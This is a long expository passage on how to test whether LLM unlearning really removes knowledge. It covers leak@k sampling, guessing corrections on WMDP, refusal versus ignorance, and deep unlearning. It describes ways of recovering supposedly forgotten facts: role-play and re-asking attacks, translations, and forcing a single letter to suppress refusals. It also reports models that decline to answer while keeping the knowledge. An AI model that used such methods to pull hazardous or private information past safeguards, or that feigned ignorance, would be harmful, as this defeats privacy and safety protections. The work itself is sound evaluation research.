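Most facts can be worded in many ways. One TOFU question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that answered that she typically writes in English "to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the unlearned model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." They call this spurious unlearning. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of another author's parents by repeating the word "always", and its scores all fell to zero. A near-zero probability therefore doesn't show whether a model has forgotten a fact or is broken.

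English is an easy guess, so the example about Hsiao is weak evidence by itself. Li, Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate how close answers were in meaning to the original ones, and NPO's answers were considerably closer than a reference model's. But in their main comparison, on a model of the same size, NPO with an added term for the retain set and the reference model both scored 0.58 on a measure of memorisation. That measure combines four metrics of string probability and overlap, one of which uses paraphrased answers.

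Their explanation, which they call the squeezing effect, starts from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original model answers the question about Camila Flores's child with "Her child is Wyatt Ross" (probability 0.80), "Wyatt Ross" (0.12), "It's Wyatt" (0.05) or something else (0.03 in total). Unlearning cuts the first reply, which is the tested sentence, to 0.01. If the others keep their proportions, they rise to about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.15. The tested sentence has lost about 99% of its probability, but 85% of the model's replies still name Wyatt.

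When gradient ascent on the loss lowers the probability of a target token y, the other tokens need not keep their relative proportions, and the mathematics suggests that the most likely ones gain most. The derivative of log P(y) is 1 − P(y) with respect to the target's own logit and −P(v) with respect to the logit of any other token v. A step of size η on the logits alone would therefore lower the target's logit by η(1 − P(y)) and raise the logit of each other token by ηP(v). The logit of a token with probability 0.1 would rise a hundred times as much as that of a token with probability 0.001. In a trained model, the most likely alternatives are often the first words of a paraphrase.

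In a real network the logits are not independent, because all wordings share the same weights, so lowering the probability of one sentence may also lower that of its paraphrases. To measure what happens, Li, Wang and colleagues drew many answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. The most probable group was also the closest in meaning to the answers they wanted the model to forget. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, this group at first became *more* probable. Gradient ascent later ruined the model and the effect disappeared, but under NPO it persisted. They propose adding the model's own high-probability answers to the forget set.

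The wording of the question also affects how probable the model finds the correct answer. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares this effect across types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO, a relative of NPO. Questions reworded with a modal verb made the correct answer more probable than other rewordings of the same question 67.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for questions with altered word order. The gap was wider before unlearning (77.7% against 37.6%), so the unlearning did not create it. But a developer who tests only one phrasing may pick one that makes the correct answer look improbable.

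### Improbable, yet more probable than any rival

Suppose unlearning does lower the probability of every wording that names Wyatt, and their total falls from 0.90 to 0.04. Noah now has 0.03, Emma 0.02 and Liam 0.01, and the remaining 0.90 is spread over thousands of replies, none above 0.03. Wyatt's probability has fallen by over 95% in absolute terms, but by a relative measure the model still has the fact, because Wyatt remains the most probable reply and greedy decoding will produce his name every time. If a tester offers only these four names, Wyatt is again the top choice, with 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%, of the probability.

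TOFU includes a relative measure, the truth ratio, which divides the average length-normalised probability of several wrong answers by that of a reworded right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues report one minus this ratio, so that lower values indicate more forgetting, and for the question about Hsiao it fell from 0.63 to 0.34. They present 0.34 as misleadingly low, but it means that the wrong answers were on average only 66% as probable as the right one. The unlearned model therefore still favoured the right answer, and it is a mistake to read the fall as complete forgetting. Tests can also rank whole answer texts against each other, as some work on individual neurons does.

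Relative measures also have the advantage of partly cancelling the effects of style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports the effect of replacing each answer option in ordinary multiple-choice tests with its most probable paraphrase. For a small model on one set of easy science questions, this raised the log-likelihood of right answers by 1.50 on average and of wrong ones by 1.79. If these are natural logarithms, wording alone changed the probabilities by a factor of four to six. An unlearning method that lowered the probability of one wording by that much might have changed little except how the model tends to phrase the answer.

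The absolute probability of a text still determines how often it appears when a program samples the model's answers. Wyatt's 4% would matter far more to someone who can ask a hundred times than to someone who asks once.

### Small probabilities and repeated sampling

If a single sample leaks the answer with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reisizadeh and colleagues generalise this to graded scores. A grader gives each sample a leakage score S between 0 and 1, and leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k samples:

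leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

To estimate it, they draw n samples, where n is at least k, and imagine picking k of them at random. If c of the n samples leak and scores are simply 0 or 1, there are C(n − c, k) ways to pick k samples without a leak, out of C(n, k) ways in all. (C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.) The estimate is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose one of ten answers leaks, so n = 10 and c = 1. The fraction simplifies to (10 − k)/10, and the estimate to k/10. So leak@1 is 0.1, leak@5 is 0.5 and leak@10 is 1. If the leaking answer is only partly right and scores 0.6, these become 0.06, 0.3 and 0.6. When the answers have several different scores, the estimate comes from applying the same count at every threshold between 0 and 1 and integrating.

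The estimates are right on average, even though a single leak gives an estimate of 1. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one leak in ten samples is 65%. So 65% of such batches would give an estimate of 1 and 35% would give 0, which average to 0.65. The estimates are very noisy when k is close to n, which is why Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 samples per question and stopped at k = 128.

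The problem that leak@k measures does not show up in averages. On TOFU after NPO, 19.0% of questions leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5% of answers leaked under sampling, which is almost no difference. But questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. An earlier method by Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn also used sampling but scored each sample separately, so it did not measure how the risk grows with repeated attempts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a more recent benchmark, lists plain sampling among the ways to recover unlearned knowledge.

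These are the leak@k results for TOFU, with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. A classifier graded each answer by whether it implied the true answer.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

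The reference model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it "leaked" on 62% of the questions in 128 attempts by guessing. Most of NPO's 0.745 could therefore be guessing too, and only the excess of about 0.12 over the reference model is evidence of surviving knowledge. RULE repeatedly samples the model and adds whatever leaks to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is far below what ignorance would produce, so the model has evidently learned to avoid the right answers. That may be ideal for a developer who never wants the text to appear, but it differs from lacking the knowledge.

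On MUSE-News, which asks about BBC articles, leak@k rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128 for NPO, and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. As with bus route 669, some of the right answers may be guesses, since the most revealing of 128 samples from the reference model correctly gave 100 gigabytes as the amount of data hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker.

The multiple-choice results on the biology part of WMDP are the hardest to interpret. Leak@k rose with k for RMU, but a model guessing at random would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. NPO stayed flat at 26% because unlearning had disrupted the model's ability to choose an option. A better test lets the models answer freely and has another language model grade their answers. On this test, the RMU model leaked more as k grew under unrestricted sampling but hardly leaked at all under restrictive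 settings. The NPO model produced gibberish.

Top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, was usually the most influential setting. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant even at temperature 1. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce such a limit, but anyone with the weights can remove it.

### Related text outside the forget set

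All these measures start from answers the tester already has. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how unlearning affects a model's handling of related text outside the forget set in *The Erasure Illusion*. If a developer makes a model unlearn a novel, for example, one might expect the model to do worse on fan fiction based on it.

To produce such text automatically, they first fine-tuned the original model on the forget set. They then generated new sentences and kept those that were fluent, that fine-tuning had made more probable, and whose activations in the original model were far from those of the forget-set sentences. The increase in probability suggests that the forget set teaches something relevant to the sentence. They tested three models, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biology texts from WMDP. Four of their seven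 metrics use the probability of the text or of its tokens. The other three involve searching for a prompt that brings the text back, partly reversing the weight changes, and reading predictions from an earlier layer.

In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the average scores for the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation. Usually the new sentences appeared less thoroughly forgotten. The gap in likelihood was 2.13 standard deviations for the novel, with Llama-3 and NPO, and 0.15 for the toxic comments, with Zephyr. One metric, which adjusts likelihood for how compressible a text is, made the new sentences look more forgotten in every WMDP comparison, though.

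The result supports the conclusion that a score on the forget set doesn't predict the score on related text. It doesn't show how much related knowledge typically survives, because Jia and colleagues selected sentences to be difficult cases, and the gaps shrank when they required less distance. Their main table also compares scores only after unlearning. A model tends to find text it wrote more probable than human prose, so some of the gap may have existed before unlearning. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel could also make a sentence more probable by teaching vocabulary or style instead of facts, although 90% of the new sentences fell into topics that the novel dominated.

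Whether the gap matters depends on the purpose of the forgetting. Jia and colleagues say that metrics don't need this test when the aim is to delete exact data, such as someone's personal details, but they think it is needed when the motive is copyright or safety. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to evaluate this broader kind of forgetting faithfully.

How the model learned a fact also affects how well unlearning works. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts in different forms, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then tried to remove facts by gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and subtracting the resulting change in weights. They measured knowledge as the average probability of correctly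 completing a wording used in neither training nor unlearning. This guards against the simplest kind of spurious unlearning, in which only the trained sentence becomes improbable.

Facts the models had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than facts learned in one. Giving the retain set three wordings made unlearning easier, and giving both sets three wordings improved the results overall. Mixing facts together had the largest effect. When a fact had shared a passage with facts meant to survive, the trade-off score was almost always close to 0.5, meaning the methods removed wanted and unwanted facts at about the same rate. Facts learned separately generally gave 0.6 or more. Removing everything in a passage worked better than removing one fact from it. Unlearning also worked better when the training passages gave each fact its own sentence.

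These were fine-tuned models, and Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri leave pretraining to future work. But biographies on the web look more like their mixed passages than like TOFU, where each fact has its own question and answer. A method that does well on TOFU may have benefited from the tidy way the model learned the material.

### What a low probability allows a developer to claim

A developer can use the probability of a secret string to estimate precisely how often a model will reveal it. Suppose an unlearned model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a leaked ten-digit phone number in each reply, and it gives ten million such replies a month. It will reveal the number about ten times a month. The developer can judge that probability without a reference model, because a random guess at ten digits would be right once in ten billion tries. The model is 10,000 times more likely to produce the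 number than a random guess, so some trace of the training remains, and the developer can decide whether ten disclosures a month are acceptable.

No such calculation is possible for a fact such as who Camila's child is, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every sentence that expresses it. The developer has to sample answers instead, and the model may still leak the fact even if no sampled answer does. If 200 answers to a question contain no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate someone who drew 128 answers would have an 85% chance of getting the name at least once. A defensible claim would specify the questions, the decoding settings and the number of samples, and would say that the unlearned model named Wyatt no more often than a reference model did. That claim would still cover only open-ended answers, and a model that almost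 never gives Wyatt's name in those might still pick it from a list of four.

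## Asking the model questions

On the answering conception, the obvious way to test for a fact is to ask about it and grade the reply. An open question tests recall. To answer "Who is Camila Flores's child?", a model has to assign a higher probability to Wyatt Ross's name than to anything else it might write, including "I don't know". A multiple-choice question tests recognition, because the name only has to be more probable than the other options.

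*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology texts, gives an idea of how much it helps a model to see the answer options. In one version of WMDP's biology test, the prompt contains only the question. A program calculates the length-normalised probability of each of the four options as a reply and takes the highest as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the ordinary test and 46.3% on this version, which omits 197 questions that make no sense without the options. Even this version doesn't test free recall, because the program compares only four candidates, one of which is right.

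Recognition tests can also get past a refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put the WMDP questions to two models that had not undergone unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time when the questions were open-ended, but almost never when it had to choose a letter. When choosing a letter, it was right about as often on the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused. The instruction to reply with a single letter seems to be responsible for the drop in refusals. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, adding the instruction cut the probability of a refusal's typical first word from about 0.5 to 0.05, with the answer options shown in both cases.

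This makes multiple choice a good way to find knowledge that a model would otherwise decline to give, but the results are a poor guide to what users will get. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP tests whether a model retains hazardous knowledge, not whether it would share it in a helpful form.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing should still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

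accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4,

so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. An accuracy of 40% implies that k = 0.2. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 20 and guesses correctly on 20 of the other 80. For tests with other numbers of options, *MuseBench* (2026) uses the general form, (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the accuracy of random guessing.

Taking off a third of a mark for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 40 right and 60 wrong comes to 40 − 20 = 20. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses this kind of negative marking as a way to deter guessing when a test also allows abstention.

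The correction changes how large an effect looks. RMU roughly halved Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, from 63.7% to 31.2%, but k fell 84%, from 0.52 to 0.08.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. But a model might rule out two options on every question and never know which of the other two is right. It would score 50%, and the formula would give an estimate that it knows a third of the answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes students with partial knowledge making informed guesses of this kind.

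The formula also assumes that the model always picks an option. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compares scoring a model by its written answer with scoring it by the letter that has the highest logit, and attributes the low accuracy of some unlearned models to the format of their answers. A model that writes a paragraph without choosing a letter gets no credit when its written answer is scored, even if it still contains the knowledge being tested.

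Guesses can also follow a habit, such as always choosing B. To check for this, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) puts the options of ten questions into all 24 possible orders. The model got 94.6% of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards, so k fell from 0.93 to 0.30. Always choosing the same letter would have scored exactly 25%, so habit alone can't explain the 47.5%.

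### Scores below chance

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual assumption that accuracy close to 25% indicates successful unlearning. On this view, a much lower score should cause concern. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions right, the formula gives k = −0.2, but a share can't be negative. Random guessing would score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that avoids the right answer so consistently probably has information about which answer it is.

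A model that ranks the right answer first on 25 four-option questions and last on another 75 scores 25%, the same as guessing, so average accuracy can hide this pattern. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore ranks all four options by probability and records how often the right one comes last. An ignorant model should rank it last about a quarter of the time.

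A model may also score low because it has learned something false. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that Camila's child is Noah, when the true answer is Wyatt. If Noah is among the options, the model may choose him every time and score zero, whether or not it retains anything about Wyatt. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) tests for this by offering the true answer, one false answer from the unlearning data, and others that the model never trained on. If training only added false alternatives without removing the truth, the model should prefer Wyatt and Noah to the rest. The test measures the spread of probability as entropy, −Σ P ln P, which is 1.39 when four options are equally likely and 0.69 when two of them split all the probability equally.

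### Questions that need no hazardous knowledge

Even a model with none of the hazardous knowledge may score well above 25%. According to *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest option on WMDP's biology questions would score 46%. In the same study, three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, while independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. Removing those 405 leaves 868 that are harder to guess. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89.1% on the removed questions and 64.6% on the rest.

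Some of the discarded questions may have been sound. *BenchMarker* gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question must be about recycling. The second kind of reasoning uses knowledge of the subject, so a filter that removes every question answerable from the options alone is likely to discard some good ones.

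These shortcuts affect what a score near 25% means. A model in *Deep Ignorance* trained on heavily filtered data scored 39.9% on the full set and 34.7% on the harder one. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the full set to 31.2%. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and the filter may have missed some texts. But if a model that never learned most of the material gets about 40%, RMU probably didn't just remove facts from Zephyr, but also stopped it from using clues in the options.

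Some WMDP questions test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 cybersecurity questions that found 20 of this kind, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. A model that started at 58%, dropped to chance on the other 108 questions and stayed at 58% on these 20 would score about 30%. The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44.0%, gives 28.0%, close to its actual score of 28.2% after RMU. With the guessing correction, that score would imply that a small amount of hazardous knowledge remained, although perfectly selective unlearning could have produced the same score.

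The texts used for unlearning may not match the test either. *SHRED* (2026) looked for keywords from each correct answer in WMDP's forget texts and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidences. There is little reason to expect unlearning to remove an answer that the forget texts don't contain.

Shortcuts can make forgotten knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack meant to recover the knowledge. Accuracy rose on 21 of them. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the attack having partly restored the model's skill at guessing.

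### Refusal, invention, gibberish and ignorance

Suppose someone asks three unlearned models who Camila's child is. One declines to answer, one answers "Noah", and one prints a string of repeated symbols. All three score zero, but none of these replies reliably shows ignorance. A reference model that never encountered the family might decline or guess, and so might a model that knows the answer.

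Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that low scores on WMDP's biology questions can come from clearly different behavior. Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" made it refuse many open questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high, so it had kept much of the knowledge. RMU lowered the accuracy without teaching the model to decline. The RMU model refused 1.4% of open questions, close to the original model's 1.9%. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description and the NPO model repeated odd tokens.

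An unlearned model may choose "I don't know" because of where the option appears rather than because it is uncertain. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added this as a fifth option, the original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. As a control for this kind of test, Gu and colleagues replaced the fifth option with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California, and models unlearned with NPO and similar methods still chose it at a high rate. When they shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the remark 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance, which showed that the model had been avoiding the first four positions.

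That control doesn't fully explain the 94.2%, because Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' text instead of their letters. But a damaged model might still assign a higher probability to a stock apology than to a technical phrase. The scoring method matters a great deal here, as an RMU model chose "I don't know" only 8.8% of the time in Gu and colleagues' test.

Refusals can also be unstable. A model that underwent RMU and was then trained to say "I don't know" declined 63.4% of open questions, but it declined both the question and a simple follow-up in only 26.2% of cases. Gu and colleagues consider such refusals shallow. But answering the follow-up doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, since it may have made it up.

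A more direct check is to remove the model's tendency to refuse and test it again. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes doing this by deleting the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. For ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, accuracy on the biology questions did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. So refusal was not what kept that model's score low. Results for other models in the experiment were unclear, in several cases because unlearning had left them too incoherent to test.

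Unlearned models can also give incoherent replies to questions far outside the forget set. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that standard benchmarks miss. On up to 98.7% of their test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to questions that the original model could answer. A developer therefore needs to read the model's replies to harmless questions too before treating a wrong answer about Camila as a sign that the model has forgotten her.

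### How a few questions stand in for many

A disposition to answer covers every way of asking, but a benchmark includes only a few. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It uses direct, reverse and indirect questions to test 25 facts about each of four real topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle, so the model has to work out which event is meant. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as known if the model gives it in response to any of them.

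After RMU training on direct questions only, a small Llama model was scored as knowing 4% of the facts when the questions were direct. The score was 80% with indirect questions included and 100% with reverse questions. The unlearned model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in unrelated questions, but not to the word in lower case. That would explain the difference in scores, since the direct questions contain the name and the others don't.

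The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks because a reverse question states the 73 seconds and asks only for the name of a very famous shuttle. A model could answer correctly without having retained the number. The indirect questions don't have this weakness, and they are enough to show that the 4% was misleading.

Broader training closed much of the gap for other methods. Adding reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the training data cut NPO's rate on reverse questions from 92% to 0%, but RMU's only from 100% to 96%. Some apparent successes had other drawbacks. With several methods, about 80% of the Llama model's replies to forget-set questions were gibberish after all four topics had been removed in turn. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to give a readable refusal and produced no gibberish.

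### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how well a good benchmark score predicts resistance to determined questioning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of them, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt. The other four, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the model's weights. AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.

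The main benchmark score was forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of a reference model. A value near 1 means the test found almost no sign of a difference. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 whether the forget set contained 2, 10 or 20 authors. RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765. SPUL and ICUL started at 0.266 and 0.405 and fell almost to zero with 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the next stage.

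That stage used the 40 questions about two authors. A second language model put each question to the unlearned model in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, rewording and unfinished text. It revised failed attempts and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality | Recovery, all eight styles | Recovery, plain re-asking | Recovery, multiple choice |
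|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 87.5% | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The results range from 72.8% to 84.3%, but the highest is for RMU, which had the lowest forget quality of the four methods. The methods that scored above 0.9 were all close to 75%.

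Plain re-asking did better than the average style for every method except RMU, so much of the gap has little to do with clever attacks. Forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, while the second stage evaluates what the model writes, and the two can give different results even when the question is ordinary. With only 40 questions, forget quality can also miss sizeable differences.

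Multiple-choice questions recovered the least information, although recognition is normally easier than recall. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a constrained format makes recovery harder. The scoring may also have contributed, because a short choice contains less of the full reference sentence than an open reply does.

The comparison has no reference model, so it is unclear how much knowledge the recoveries represent. In the headline example, SimNPO's model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an answer anyone might guess from his surname. Other recoveries are much more convincing. AltPO's model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and NPO's model reproduced word for word a long sentence about another author's parents.

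The automatic scoring is another reason for doubt. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that the scoring had counted as recoveries. One of these scored 0.739 even though it gave the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer. A model never trained on text about the authors could have "recovered" some answers in this way.

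The missing baseline makes a large difference. If a reference model's rate were 20%, NPO, at 72.8%, would keep 78% of the original model's advantage over it. If the reference rate were 60%, NPO would keep only 47%. Questions that leaked under one method were not much more likely to leak under another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29, which counts against guessing as the whole explanation. Easily guessed questions should have leaked under every method, though noisy scoring would also weaken the correlations.

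The researchers also translated the questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without the strategic prompting. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it is based on word overlap with the reference answer instead of a model's judgement. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would score close to zero. The rates were 10% for German and 0% for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which fits that explanation. They don't show that the facts were hard to get from the model in those languages.

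Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that hostile prompts add little once the ordinary questions are varied enough. They tried role-play, other languages and similar techniques on models trained with their broader data. Adding these prompts to the ordinary wordings raised the share of known facts by at most 2 percentage points. For NPO on the small Llama model, for example, the share stayed at 29%.

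### Information inaccessibility

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that privacy requires more than behavioural forgetting, their term for good results on a fixed set of questions. Their stronger standard, information inaccessibility, holds when nobody can recover the information by any of a stated family of methods, which they call access paths. These include paraphrases, translations, images and deliberate extraction, and the relevant ones depend on the privacy claim.

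Lizzo and Heck propose testing at three levels of difficulty. Testers first ask the original benchmark questions, then change the form of the questions while keeping the meaning. Finally, they try to extract the information by any means that the claim of inaccessibility is supposed to cover, including further training. Lizzo and Heck concede that no set of tests can certify that the information is inaccessible. Each test can only rule out some ways the claim might fail.

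Their evidence comes from translations of TOFU and their own unlearning method, UNLEARN. A model passed if its forget quality was above 0.1. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English (0.257), Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and Hindi written in Roman letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi written in its usual script (0.040). After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi (0.154) but failed in English (0.002).

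These results show that a pass in one language doesn't guarantee a pass in another. It is less clear whether the Hindi failure means anyone could recover the facts. Forget quality in Hindi was about 10⁻¹⁶ before unlearning, so 0.040 is a very large improvement, though still below an arbitrary threshold. A low value means only that the unlearned model differs from the reference model, and either surviving knowledge or damage to the model can cause that. In the same paper, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general performance to zero, and its forget quality was about 10⁻²². Performance in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after unlearning in English, so damage may also explain part of the failure there. Asking the questions in Hindi and reading the answers would help settle whether the facts can be recovered.

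### Why realistic questions may be enough

A company that offers a model only through its own website might reply that it doesn't need the knowledge to be inaccessible. It cares about how the model tends to answer the questions people actually ask, and it can draw a fair sample of those from its records. If unlearning only masks a disposition, the mask stays in place for as long as the company controls the model. Gu and colleagues similarly designed their follow-up question to represent typical users who ask again, not attackers.

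Lizzo and Heck answer that a fixed set of questions can support a claim only about those questions. The company can accept this limit because it only wants to make a claim about its own users' questions. But its sample then has to cover everything ordinary users do, including asking in Hindi and rewording a question after an unhelpful reply. In the Microsoft and UMass Amherst study, simply re-asking produced a recovery rate of about 80%, so a realistic test would probably have exposed the problem.

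A small number of persistent users can also account for much of the leakage. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 people ask about Camila's child once, and the model gives the child's name to 1% of them. The other 10 keep trying, and 80% of them succeed. The model then gives the name to about 18 people, including 8 of the persistent users. Even one person could be too many if the fact is private, since that person can publish it.

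In realistic use, people also make requests that depend on a fact without asking for it. Someone might ask the model to draw the Ross family tree or work out who Wyatt's grandmother is.

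## Testing whether the model can infer or use the fact

The reasoning conception covers two abilities, and each needs its own test. Researchers test whether a model can still infer a forgotten fact by checking whether the facts it kept imply the forgotten one. They test whether it still uses the fact by asking questions that seem to require it as a step, such as in what year Camila's child was born.

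### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues, who invented the Ross family, call unlearning superficial if it removes the target fact but leaves others that imply it. Unlearning is deep if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Let K be the set of facts the original model knows, U the set that unlearning removed, and R a list of inference rules. Applying the rules to the remaining facts until they yield nothing new gives the deductive closure, Ω(K \ U, R). Unlearning is deep if the target k is not in it:

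k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Suppose K contains three facts: Camila's child is Wyatt (the target), Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. If unlearning removes only the target, the other two facts still imply it, so it stays in the closure. The developer must also remove one of those two facts, but does not need to remove both. Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set U* as a set of facts whose removal blocks the deduction, where removing only some of them would not. Here there are two such sets, the target plus the fact that Xavier is Camila's husband, and the target plus the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

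Recall is the share of a minimal set that unlearning removed, taking whichever minimal set it covered best. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept:

Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because the one fact that could have stayed is gone.

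In larger families, the model can infer the target in more ways. If it knows that Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and that Nora is Camila's child, the developer must block that inference too. Forgetting a single fact in EDU-RELAT can mean removing more than ten. Finding the best-covered minimal set is NP-hard in general, so Wu and colleagues approximate it. For each combination of facts that implies the target, their program picks one fact at random to remove. It then repeats this process for every fact it has picked, and finally restores any that it didn't need to remove. For more than half of the facts, repeated runs produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

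They fine-tuned four models on the dataset's 700 facts, then tried to make them forget 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact on its own without losing much else. But when they applied the inference rules, no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. At that accuracy, the model loses about 160 other facts when it forgets one. Accuracy fell more on family relationships than on biographies.

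A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient threshold, because at any recall below 1 the model still has either the target fact or all the facts needed to deduce it. If a minimal set contains ten facts and unlearning removes eight of them, the target can still be deduced.

In this test, researchers ask the model about each fact directly, then apply the rules themselves to the facts it got right. The result shows what someone could deduce from the model's answers, not whether the model would combine them. The test also has the weaknesses of direct questions, since it counts a premise as removed when the model merely fails to state it.

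### Evidence that makes a fact likely

Many facts about real people and companies can't be deduced by a simple rule. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) describes a model that should forget who runs a company but still knows that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. These facts don't prove that the person is the CEO, but they are good evidence for it.

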